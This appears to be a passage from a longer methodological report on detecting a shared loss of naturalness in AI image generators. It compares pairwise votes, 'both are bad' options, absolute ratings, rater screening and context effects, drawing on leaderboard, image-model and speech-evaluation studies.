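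The team plans to ask raters about a named property such as skin. Raters who follow that instruction will not choose a glossy sample just because it is attractive. But if both samples have lost the same amount of naturalness, the comparison will not show the loss, however the question is worded.

### Letting raters reject both samples

Chatbot Arena lets voters choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The last option adds an absolute judgement to the comparison, so it can reveal a quality loss that both samples share.

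Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the decision with a threshold. The voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the quality that they consider acceptable, and otherwise picks the better one. Their model can be combined with Bradley-Terry by using Gumbel errors. If the threshold is r,

P(both are bad) = exp(−(exp(q_A) + exp(q_B)) × exp(−r))

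In the earlier case, A and B both fall by 0.8. If r is about 0.68, so that raters rejected 10% of the pairs a year ago, the team should expect the following from 1,000 votes.

| Vote | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A is more natural | 539 | 386 |
| B is more natural | 361 | 259 |
| Both look unnatural | 100 | 355 |

A still wins 59.9% of the decisive votes, but the figure in the third row has more than tripled. The extra option makes the shared loss visible without a photograph or an older version for comparison, provided that the raters' threshold has not changed.

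But thresholds can move. If raters have got used to waxy portraits and their threshold has also dropped by 0.8, they will still reject 100 pairs. If the generators haven't changed but raters have become stricter by 0.8, they will reject 355.

Data from Chatbot Arena show that this is a practical concern. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of language models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Meanwhile, the ranking held steady, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among votes from the same network address, which the researchers used to follow individual voters, so changes in who voted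 don't fully explain it.

Across the whole site, new and better models roughly offset the rising standards. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over that period. Absolute ratings barely changed despite a large shared improvement, and they could also miss a large shared loss if standards fell. These votes are about text, and people's standards for images may change at a different speed or in the other direction.

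Including samples that don't change partly solves the problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's strictness from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The team could do something similar by mixing last year's stored portraits into this year's study. If raters reject the stored portraits more often than they did last year, the raters have changed.

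The team also has to analyze the third row separately. *CoArena* (2026), an evaluation platform for AI agents, records "both unacceptable" as a distinct label but counts it as a tie when it computes ratings, with half a win for each side. Applied to the votes above, this rule would shrink A's lead over B from 62 Elo points to 44. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the two generators had become closer in quality and would not know that both had become worse. The team can fix this by publishing the share of rejected pairs next to the ratings.

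### Keeping an older version in the pool

The team can also compare each generator with its own earlier version. If last year's A is at 1.0 and this year's is at 0.2, raters should choose the older portrait 69.0% of the time. Comparing B's two versions would give the same figure, and the two results together would show that both generators had declined equally. The Korean call-centre experiment detected its flat voice this way.

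Votes between versions may also be unusually sensitive. If the factor of 1.37 from Chatbot Arena applied here, the older portrait would win 75.0% of the votes instead of 69.0%. That would help the team detect a change, but the ordinary formula for converting votes into a gap would overstate its size. Versions of the same model also tie more often than unrelated models (44% of votes versus 35%), so the team should decide in advance how to treat ties.

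An older version is a weaker reference than a photograph because it may have drifted already. In the example, last year's A was 1.0 below real photographs, and a vote between the versions does not measure that earlier gap. The older version will also have had other faults, and fixing them can hide a new loss. Suppose this year's A gains 1.0 on the latent scale for much better hands and loses 0.8 for worse skin. It would win 55.0% of the votes on the general question of which portrait looks more real. To find the loss in skin quality, the team has to ask about skin specifically or crop out the hands.

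The team should store the portraits rather than rely on access to the old model, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite earlier research which found that the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently.

### Why a leaderboard rating depends on its pool

A leaderboard turns many pairwise votes into one rating per generator. The rating describes a generator's position relative to the others it has been compared with, directly or through a chain of other generators, rather than its absolute quality.

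Li and colleagues' ratings of image editors illustrate this. Google's Nano Banana has 1325 points on LMArena, the public leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena, and 1062 in their own calculation. The 263-point difference doesn't mean the model is worse in the second list, because the two lists have different pools, judges and prompts, and each has its own arbitrary zero. Even Nano Banana's lead over the open model Bagel differs, at 283 points on LMArena and 172 in the other list.

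If every generator on a leaderboard lost 0.8 in naturalness over a year, their ratings could all stay the same. A new generator that matched last year's A would beat this year's A in 69.0% of votes and enter the leaderboard 139 points above it. Users would probably take this for progress, although the new generator would only have restored the naturalness that the others had lost.

Leaderboards can measure change over time if they keep unchanged older models in the pool and continue to show them to voters. Old and new models then share opponents, so the analyst can place them on a common scale. Without comparisons that connect them, two groups of generators have no common scale. If voters choose the sample they prefer, the scale measures preference, so it would reflect changing taste for gloss along with any change in naturalness.

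### What comparisons do well

The cancellation that hides shared drift also removes differences in how strict raters are. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) notes that some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. In a comparison, a rater's general strictness applies to both samples and cancels out. Raters don't have to agree on what "good" means, or remember how they used the word an hour ago.

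Teachers have the same difficulty marking essays. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton et al., 2026) describes schools that have assessors pick the better of two pieces of work, because standards vary between assessors and one person can mark inconsistently. This produces a good ranking of a year group. But if the whole group wrote worse essays than the previous year's, assessors who compared the essays only with one another could not tell.

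Comparisons also show small differences that a coarse scale can hide. Two portraits may both deserve a 4 out of 5, while most people who see them side by side think one is slightly more natural. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured this with a language model as the judge. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, 59.8% ended in a tie when the model scored each answer separately, but only 3.9% did when it compared them directly, and its decisions improved. Very small differences still require many votes, with a gap of 0.1 taking about sixteen times as many as a gap of 0.4.

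A pairwise vote on naturalness would be a good way for the team to decide which of two candidate versions B's developer should release. It is less suited to deciding whether either version is natural enough.

### The case for pairwise judging by models

*GenArena*, by Li and colleagues, makes the strongest recent case for comparisons, using vision-language models as judges instead of people. It had the same judges score the outputs in each pair separately and also compare them directly, then measured how often each method agreed with human choices. For Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, agreement was higher with comparisons.

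| Task | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing (EditScore-Bench) | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Most other judges improved too, though one specialised reward model did slightly worse on EditScore-Bench, at 73.3% instead of 75.0%.

Ties explain part of the gain. On EditScore-Bench, Qwen3-VL gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs and ranked them in the wrong order in 18.2%. When a direct comparison allowed ties, the judge called one in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Li and colleagues therefore made the judge pick a winner twice, with the images in opposite order, and recorded a tie only if the two answers conflicted. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, this raised accuracy from 54.9% to 83.9%.

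For seven image editors, rankings based on comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the LMArena ranking, while rankings based on separate scores had a correlation of 0.36. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only seven editors and the two methods used different judges.

Most of this case concerns ranking the editors correctly, which doesn't help detect drift they all share. If all seven had lost the same amount of naturalness, the ranking and both correlations would be unchanged. The forced choice also removes an opportunity to notice the loss, because the judge can't report that both images look unnatural. The judge's instructions ask about match with the request, preservation of the original picture, general quality and any written text, so naturalness is at most one consideration among several.

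A judge that gives visibly different images the same score may also miss a small decline in quality from one year to the next, so a team that relied on the judge's average score could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

The finding that separate scores are inconsistent has limited relevance to detecting drift. Li and colleagues ran one judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, five times on each pair and counted a change in the scores only if it changed which image won. A judge could often fail this test on close pairs and still give almost the same average over hundreds of images. To find out whether such an average can reveal drift, someone would have to repeatedly score images with a known loss of naturalness and check whether the average falls.

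## Rating one sample at a time

Absolute ratings can reveal a loss of quality that A and B share, because a rater can give every portrait in the study a 2, unlike in a vote between the two. But ratings from different years are comparable only if a 2 means much the same to this year's raters as it did to last year's. That depends on the wording of the question, the labels on the scale and the choice of raters.

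### The procedure

The usual procedure, called absolute category rating, comes from telephone engineering. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), also called P.800, defines it for speech and is still in force.

To apply it to portraits, the team first writes a question and labels the grades. ITU accepts new labels in its video methods, so the team could replace the standard "excellent" to "bad" with grades from "completely natural skin" to "very unnatural skin". Raters begin with a few practice portraits to learn the controls and get an idea of the range to come. The analyst discards the grades from this practice.

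In the main session, each rater sees one portrait at a time and gives it a whole-number grade. The software mixes portraits from all the generators and shuffles them separately for each rater, so that tiredness or a run of bad pictures doesn't lower the grades of just one generator. Raters don't know which generator made which portrait. Suppose ten people each rate the same 100 portraits from A, giving 300 fives, 400 fours, 200 threes and 100 twos. A's mean opinion score is the average of these 1,000 grades, 3.9.

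The ITU wrote this procedure for laboratories. The ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021) adapts it for online raters, to complement laboratory tests.

### From latent quality to a grade

The statistical model of these ratings treats each boundary between two grades as a cut-off on the line of latent quality. Let q be a generator's quality and t_k the lowest perceived quality that earns grade k. If perception errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

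P(grade is k or higher) = Φ(q − t_k)

and the expected mean on a five-point scale is

1 + Φ(q − t_2) + Φ(q − t_3) + Φ(q − t_4) + Φ(q − t_5)

In the original example, photographs lie at 0 on the naturalness line, and generators A and B have both fallen from −0.4 to −1.6. Suppose raters give a 5 to anything that seems to lie above −0.5, a 4 above −1.5, a 3 above −2.5 and a 2 above −3.5. Each generator's mean rating then falls from 4.39 to 3.38, and its share of 5s falls from 54% to 14%.

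Like the threshold for calling both samples bad, these cut-offs can move because raters' standards change or because of the other samples in the test. If every cut-off has also dropped by 1.2, both means stay at 4.39.

### Ceilings and floors

Where the cut-offs are also determines how much of a loss shows up in the scores. Suppose the team asks an easier question, such as "Does this look like a person?", and raters give a 5 to anything above −2, with the other cut-offs again spaced 1 apart.

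| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, demanding question | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Share of 5s, demanding question | 54% | 14% |
| Mean, easy question | 4.94 | 4.57 |
| Share of 5s, easy question | 95% | 66% |

The loss is 1.2 in every row, but the mean falls by 1.00 under the demanding question and by only 0.37 under the easy one. Under the easy question, many of last year's portraits were so far above the top cut-off that they could lose quality and still get a 5. This is a ceiling effect, a form of scale compression. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where portraits that already get a 1 can become worse without getting a lower rating.

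Speech researchers know the problem well. Cooper and colleagues cite abundant evidence that the basic test of naturalness on isolated sentences has become saturated, which makes it hard to tell good systems apart. They recommend harder test material. The team can also try its question on last year's portraits and make the question more demanding if nearly all of them get a 5.

### The mean, the top share and ordinal regression

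Even without a ceiling, the mean grade can stay the same when a generator's output changes, because very different sets of grades can have the same average.

| Grade | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **Mean** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

C is reliably good but rarely excellent, while D gets four times as many top grades and also some poor ones. If D were last year's version of a generator and C this year's, the mean would not show that the generator had stopped producing bad portraits but had also lost most of the ones that raters found completely natural. Reward training could plausibly cause this change.

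The mean also treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although the labels may not be evenly spaced. If "excellent" counted as 6 points, D would lead by 4.4 to 4.1, but if it counted as 4.5, C would lead by 3.95 to 3.80. Cooper and colleagues class these scores as ordinal, meaning that only their order is known, and recommend tests that use only that order, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the Mann-Whitney U test.

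The share of top grades doesn't depend on the spacing between grades. It is also easy to explain, and if the top label is "could pass for a real photograph", it comes close to measuring naturalness directly. But it ignores differences among grades below the top cut-off. D's 40% would be the same whether its other 60 grades were all 4s or all 1s.

Ordinal regression uses all the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The analyst fits the formula above to the data, estimating the cut-offs along with each generator's quality. The model can also give each generator its own spread, by dividing q − t_k by that generator's standard deviation. This version puts C in the middle of the range that earns a 4, and D higher by about a sixth of that range's width, with a spread 3.3 times as wide as C's. The regression can also include a term for each rater's strictness, which helps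 when some people rated mostly A and others mostly B. But like the mean, it can't separate a loss of quality from a shift in all the cut-offs.

Publishing how many samples received each grade makes sense for a study of drift. Readers can then calculate the mean and the share of top grades themselves, and a specialist can fit a regression.

### An absolute rating that exposed a loss of realism

Shen and colleagues used the share of top grades to compare five ways of training FLUX.1 dev, an open image model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward: three earlier methods (ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO) and two of their own (Direct-Align and SRPO). SRPO scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. A general bias of the reward model, such as higher scores for redder images, raises both scores, so it largely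 cancels out in the difference.

The human evaluation used 500 prompts, 125 from each of four categories in a standard benchmark. Five people from a pool of ten trained annotators rated the results for each prompt, and three experts were also involved. The scale had four grades, and an image was excellent overall only if it was excellent on every dimension.

| Version of FLUX.1 dev | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent for realism | Excellent for aesthetics | Excellent overall |
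|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised the reward, but the share of their images rated excellent for realism fell by roughly a third. DRaFT-LV raised the reward without that loss. SRPO left the reward unchanged and greatly improved realism.

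The three versions that lost realism are a small example of shared drift. Their shares of excellent images differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a vote among them on realism would probably have been close to a tie. But all three received lower ratings than the base model. Relying on DeQA, an automatic quality measure, would have misled the researchers, since it scored all three above the base model and SRPO below it.

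A floor effect makes the losses look smaller relative to SRPO's gain, because a share of 8.2% has little room to fall. The formula for cut-offs converts DanceGRPO's loss of 2.9 points to 0.22 on the latent scale and SRPO's gain of 30.7 points to 1.11. The gain is five times the loss on that scale, compared with more than ten times in percentage points.

Shen and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Each percentage is based on about 2,500 ratings. If these were independent, the margin of error on DanceGRPO's loss would be about 1.4 points. But they are not fully independent, because people who rate the same image tend to agree and the study had a procedure for resolving discrepancies. If the five ratings of an image carried no more information than one, the margin would be about 3.1 points, slightly more than the loss itself. SRPO's gain is much larger than either margin, while the losses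 are probably real but less certain.

Experts in the developers' study trained and calibrated the annotators, which makes the grades more consistent but ties them to the developers' idea of realism. Annotators had to take off a grade for each of several problems, including oily surfaces, over-saturated colours and overly even textures. SRPO is meant to remove these faults, so raters without this training might have seen a smaller improvement.

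The annotators also had to judge these problems "compared to other images", which makes the ratings less absolute than they appear. The base model's images may have looked worse because SRPO's were in the same study. The order of the six versions is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. Finally, only one of the four prompt categories is photographs, and the others are animation, concept art and painting. A cartoon with even textures isn't a failure, so the 38.9% doesn't measure the share of SRPO's images that could pass for photographs.

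### Wording, labels and steps

Small changes to the rating form can change the scores. In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) ran several listening tests with the same recordings, varying the scale's step size and what they told listeners to rate. Both changes affected the mean scores of some systems. They also surveyed published speech papers and found that human speech scored higher on average when listeners were asked to rate its quality than when they were asked to rate its naturalness.

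A listener who hesitates between "good" and "excellent" must choose one on a whole-point scale, but can answer 4.5 on a half-point scale. Switching to half points may therefore lower the share of 5s even if the recordings haven't changed. Finer scales also add less precision than they seem to. In a test described in the University of Surrey's *Reports on Progress*, listeners could use any value on a continuous scale but tended to choose the labelled ones. In 2009, the ITU withdrew a recommendation for telephone speech because it considered the recommendation's four-point scale obsolete.

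In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) measured the effect of instructions more fully. They took 50 sentences, each spoken by a human and by three speech synthesizers, and had nine people rate each of the 200 clips from 1 to 5. They then repeated the test with different instructions and different people.

| Instruction | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human |
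|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness, with standard labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Rate naturalness, with labels that describe it | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Rate naturalness, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS comes first, second, first and last in the four rankings. This may be because its audio is clean but its delivery is less convincing, so it does well when people listen for distortion and badly when they also listen for intonation. If so, the listeners were judging different attributes, and the rankings don't contradict one another.

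Some of the differences are probably due to the listeners, since each row comes from a different group of nine. In another test, Chiang and colleagues gave the instruction from the second row to nine other people in the United States on the same website. That group rated VITS above Tacotron2, by 3.12 to 3.02, while the first group had rated it below. Scores for the same clips differed by up to 0.25 between the two groups, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The score of 3.98 for VITS is too far from the others to be explained by a change of listeners.

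### Who does the rating

Chiang and colleagues also kept the instruction fixed and varied how they recruited raters. Most of their raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks. A "good record" in the table means at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%.

| Raters | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
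| MTurk, no requirements | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, good record, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| MTurk, good record, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, good record, United Kingdom | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, good record, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Prolific (another website), United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
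| Students at the researchers' university | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

American and British workers' ratings of FastSpeech2 differed by 1.09 points, slightly more than the 1.00 that A and B lost under the demanding question. If the team recruited in the United States last year and in Britain this year, it could find a large shared loss in two generators that had not changed, while the opposite switch could hide a real loss.

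In the second row, VITS and the human recordings both score 3.74, perhaps because many of these workers could not hear the difference or were not listening. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers with good records ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic recording, and asked which was more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human recording. The 29 who chose it more than 70% of the time then rated the original clips, and their scores clearly separated all four sources.

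Careless raters compress a scale even when the true scores are far from its ends. If a share p of the grades is random, the measured difference between two means is the true difference multiplied by 1 − p. With 40% random grades, a real loss of 0.5 points appears as 0.3. Screening raters is therefore especially valuable in a study of drift, which aims to detect a loss. But Chiang and colleagues warn that screening can bias the result by changing who remains in the study. People who pass a test on waxy skin will probably judge portraits more severely than ordinary users. The team can use their scores to check whether an attentive person can see the loss, but needs a broader group to learn how many users would notice it.

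Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge such effects. Of the 80 speech papers from one 2022 conference that Chiang and colleagues examined, 62 did not name the recruitment platform, 68 did not explain how they screened raters and 51 gave no instructions. ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016) describes the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score. Cooper and colleagues ask for the number of listeners, samples and ratings per sample, the exact question, the scale and its increments, and the statistical test. The team also needs these records to repeat last year's study closely enough to compare the scores.

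### Matching the question to the attribute

A general scale from 1 to 5 works poorly for some attributes. Eldesokey and colleagues had the same six annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, judge images in several ways. The images came from three generators, with 30 prompts for each attribute. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

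| Attribute | Way of judging | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Visible artifacts | 1–5 scale for the whole image | 0.39 |
| Visible artifacts | Painting over the faulty areas | 0.82 |
| Written text | Yes/no: is the text correct? | 0.63 |
| Written text | Rating scale for the whole text | 0.81 |
| Written text | Marking each word and each insertion | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes/no | 0.47 |
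| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes/no, with three example pictures | 0.57 |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Rating of similarity, with three example pictures | 0.64 |

The word-by-word method shows why a finer question can help. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign with the words "OPEN 24 HOURS", and the generator writes "OPEN 24 24 HOURS". The answer to the yes/no question is no. The word-by-word method subtracts the one inserted word from the three correct words and divides by the three requested words, which gives a score of 0.67. Two annotators can agree on that count even if one would call the sign nearly right and the other would call it wrong.

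Annotators had difficulty judging landmarks and styles because they often didn't know what these should look like. They answered "unsure" 63% of the time without example pictures, but only 2.5% of the time with them. Even when the question is clear, someone who has never seen a building can't say whether the generator drew it correctly.

The result for artifacts is the most relevant to naturalness. On the 1–5 scale, the highest and lowest grades differed by at least two points on 62.2% of images. The comparable figure for the painted areas was 0%, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the researchers counted a disagreement as extreme only when it reached 40% of the scoring range. If the range is the whole picture, two annotators would have to differ over 40% of its area, which a warped hand could not cause. The difference in alpha is better evidence, since the two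 confidence intervals don't overlap.

Area is also a questionable measure of how bad a fault is. In the researchers' full comparison of four generators, artifact scores ranged only from 0.995 to 0.998, where 1 means no marked area. They suggest that recent generators have largely closed the gap in suppressing artifacts. The scores could instead be high because serious faults can be small. An extra finger that covers 0.2% of a portrait lowers its score by only 0.002, although it may be enough for a viewer to reject the picture. Counting the portraits with at least one marked fault would avoid compressing the scores in this way.

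A scale with low agreement on single images can still be useful for comparing generators. If raters differ because some are always stricter, or because of random error, averaging over many raters and portraits removes much of the noise, but it can't remove disagreement about what the question means. Because the 1–5 grade covered both realism and artifacts, an annotator who cared about lighting could give a picture a 5 while another who counted fingers gave it a 2.

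Smooth skin falls between these cases because it has a location but is also part of a global style. Raters using a brush would mark most of the face in every waxy portrait, which would reveal little about how waxy it was. The team wants to measure a share of portraits, so a yes/no question about the skin gives the most direct answer, while a labelled scale for skin alone would also record smaller changes. The team could pilot both formats on ordinary portraits and on copies with deliberately smoothed skin. The better format is the one that separates the two sets more clearly, even if raters agree slightly less on individual pictures.

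## How the other samples in a test change the scores

The team also has to decide which portraits to show in the same test, because this choice affects the scores. Raters tend to use the whole scale whatever the samples, which is called range-equalising bias. *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zieliński, 2015) compares it to a "rubber ruler" and describes two related biases. Centring bias shifts all the scores up or down the scale together. Stimulus spacing bias evens out the gaps between scores, so samples of nearly equal quality get scores that are too far apart.

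### The range-frequency model

In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a model of how people rate the items in a set. As Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it, a rating mixes two numbers:

rating = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the sample's position within the range. It equals the sample's distance from the worst sample divided by the distance between the worst and the best:

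R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

F is the sample's rank within the set, expressed as the share of the other samples that are worse:

F = (number of worse samples) / (N − 1)

Both values and the weight w range from 0 to 1. A rater with w = 1 attends only to distances, and a rater with w = 0 only to order. Multiplying the result by 4 and adding 1 gives a grade from 1 to 5.

Suppose raters with w = 0.5 see five portraits each year. Real photographs lie at 0 on the naturalness line, and each of this year's portraits lies 1.2 below its counterpart from last year.

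| Portrait | Position last year | Position now | R | F | Rating in both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −1.3 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

Portrait 2, for example, is 0.4 above the worst portrait in a range of 0.8, so R is 0.50. One of the other four portraits is worse, so F is 0.25. The average of R and F is 0.375, which gives a grade of 2.50.

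The mean is 3.25 in both years. Lowering every position by the same amount doesn't change the order of the portraits or the distances between them, so every rating stays the same for any value of w. Like pairwise votes, the ratings therefore don't show the loss.

The mean can even fall when a portrait improves. Suppose the developer had left four of last year's portraits unchanged and improved the worst one from −0.9 to −0.6. The range would shrink, portraits 2, 3 and 4 would be lower within it, and the mean would fall from 3.25 to 3.04.

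### Adding one real photograph

Now suppose the team includes the same real photograph, at 0 on the line, in both tests.

| | Last year | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Portrait 2 | 2.29 | 1.78 |
| Portrait 3 | 3.13 | 2.37 |
| Portrait 4 | 3.76 | 2.87 |
| Portrait 5 | 4.38 | 3.36 |
| Photograph | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| **Mean of the five portraits** | **2.91** | **2.28** |

The loss is visible again because the photograph fixes the top of the range, so the portraits' scores fall as their quality drops. The exception is Portrait 1, which gets a 1 however bad it is because it is the worst sample in the test.

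How much of the loss appears in the scores depends on w. The photograph ranks first in both years and the portraits keep their order, so F doesn't change and the whole drop comes from R. The mean would fall by 1.27 instead of 0.63 if w were 1, but if w were 0 it would stay at 2.60 and the photograph would not help reveal the loss. Scores from raters who attend only to order would show the loss only if some of last year's portraits had looked more natural than the photograph and this year's did not.

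### How people weigh range and rank

An experiment by Zieliński allows a rough estimate of w. Listeners rated 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording, most of which had lost some of their high frequencies. Some groups heard mostly good versions and others mostly poor ones, but the best and worst versions were the same for everyone. One version that all the groups heard scored up to 27.3 points higher on a 100-point scale in groups that heard mostly poor versions than in groups that heard mostly good ones.

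The range was the same in both sets, so R was too, but the version's rank changed, with F at 0.2 in the good set and 0.7 in the poor one. If listeners had used rank alone, the gap would have been 50 points, so the actual gap of 27.3 suggests that w was about 0.45. Both sets included an undamaged copy of the recording, so a real reference doesn't remove this kind of bias.

People also differ in how the other samples affect their ratings. Tripp and Brown had students turn over cards that paid them in credits and rate their satisfaction with each of 69 payments from 1 to 7. Every student earned the same total, but the average rating was 4.49 when most payments lay near the top of the range and 3.77 when most lay near the bottom. A formula combining range and rank best fitted the ratings of 21 of the 37 students, while range alone was best for eight and rank alone for another eight. If raters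 of portraits vary in the same way, including a photograph in the test will make the loss visible in most people's scores but not in everyone's.

People may also compare samples with things they remember from outside the test. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, found that students' satisfaction with their university depended on how they believed it ranked among other universities, which they had not attended. A rater who remembers many real phone snapshots might likewise judge the five portraits against those, which would make the ratings more absolute than the five-portrait model implies.

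Raters seem to settle quickly on a way of using the scale. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) had 27 people sort 30 numbers, shown one at a time, into five ordered categories. The number of items a person had put in each category after five trials correlated at 0.38 to 0.62 with the total after 30. Some of this correlation arises because the totals include the first five numbers. Participants could also see a running average for each category, which raters of portraits cannot. Even so, the team would be wise to use the same practice portraits every year, since these may influence how raters use the scale before any grade counts.

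### Zooming in on the best speech systems

Cooper and Yamagishi measured range-equalising bias on synthetic speech by removing the worst systems from a test in stages. They started with 187 systems, mostly speech synthesizers and voice converters from over a decade of research, along with some natural speech. Listeners had already rated these together in one large test. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by those scores and ran new tests with only the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%.

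The 200 new listeners were native English speakers. Each took part in only one test, and all heard about the same number of recordings. They rated overall quality on five grades from "very bad" to "very good". If these grades were absolute, a system would score the same in every test.

| Test | Systems | Ratings per system | Largest drop from original score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 |
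|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | 304 | | 2 |
| Top 50% | 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| Top 6% | 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

The system that dropped 1.28 points was a synthesizer from 2011 that came last in the smallest test. A few systems scored slightly higher than before, with the largest rise being 0.15 points for a professional audiobook recording, so the new listeners were not simply stricter. The systems that ranked low within each test lost the most, as one would expect if listeners scored the best systems about the same as before and spread the others further down the scale.

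Chance may explain some of the 1.28-point drop. Cooper and Yamagishi chose systems for their high original scores, so they may have picked some that scored well partly by chance, and those would probably have dropped anyway. They suspect that this synthesizer's original ranking was unreliable. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since an average of 304 ratings should usually be within about 0.1 of its long-run value.

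The last column shows the effect of a wide range of quality. The original test could separate only two of the 55 pairs among the eleven systems. Its listeners also heard much worse speech, which took up the lower grades and left the best systems crowded together near the top. This effect, called scale compression, eased as the worse systems were removed from the test.

The number of ratings can't fully explain the improvement, because the top-50% test had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still separated 11 pairs. The correction for multiple comparisons may explain part of it, if it was stricter in the larger tests, which compare many more pairs.

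The original wide test also ranked the best systems unreliably. The correlation between the top 11 systems' original and new scores was 0.85 in the top-50% test but only 0.42 in the top-6% test. Some systems changed places, but the two pairs that the original test had separated kept their order.

### What the skewed scores mean for shared drift

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but in the top-6% test, many recordings got a 1. Listeners in that test still gave high grades much more often than low ones, although they had not heard the poorer systems. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners stretch their grades over the scale but keep some sense of absolute quality.

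If grades depend partly on an absolute standard and partly on the other samples, absolute ratings can show part of a shared loss even without a photograph in the test. Suppose the absolute standard determines a third of each grade. A loss that would lower the mean by 1.00 on a fully absolute scale would then lower it by about 0.33. The team might detect this drop in a large study, but it could not calculate the full loss because nobody knows the true fraction. For the same reason, a steady mean would be weak evidence that the generators had not drifted.

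The skew doesn't prove that listeners have an absolute sense. The five invented portraits also get mostly high grades, with a mean of 3.25, although the raters in that model have no absolute standard. Their grades are skewed because four of the portraits are fairly close in quality and one is far below. Five of the 11 systems in the smallest speech test were natural speech, so those recordings may have been bunched near the top in the same way.

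A more direct test is to give a better set and a worse set to separate groups of people. *Methods for Reducing Context Effects in the Subjective Assessment of Synthetic Speech*, by Pavlovic, Rossi and Espesser, did this with four better and four worse speech systems, which listeners rated from 1 to 20. A group that heard all eight systems rated the two sets quite differently, but when each group heard only one set, the average ratings were almost equal. The test with separate groups is very close to the team's situation, with the worse set standing in for generators that have all drifted.

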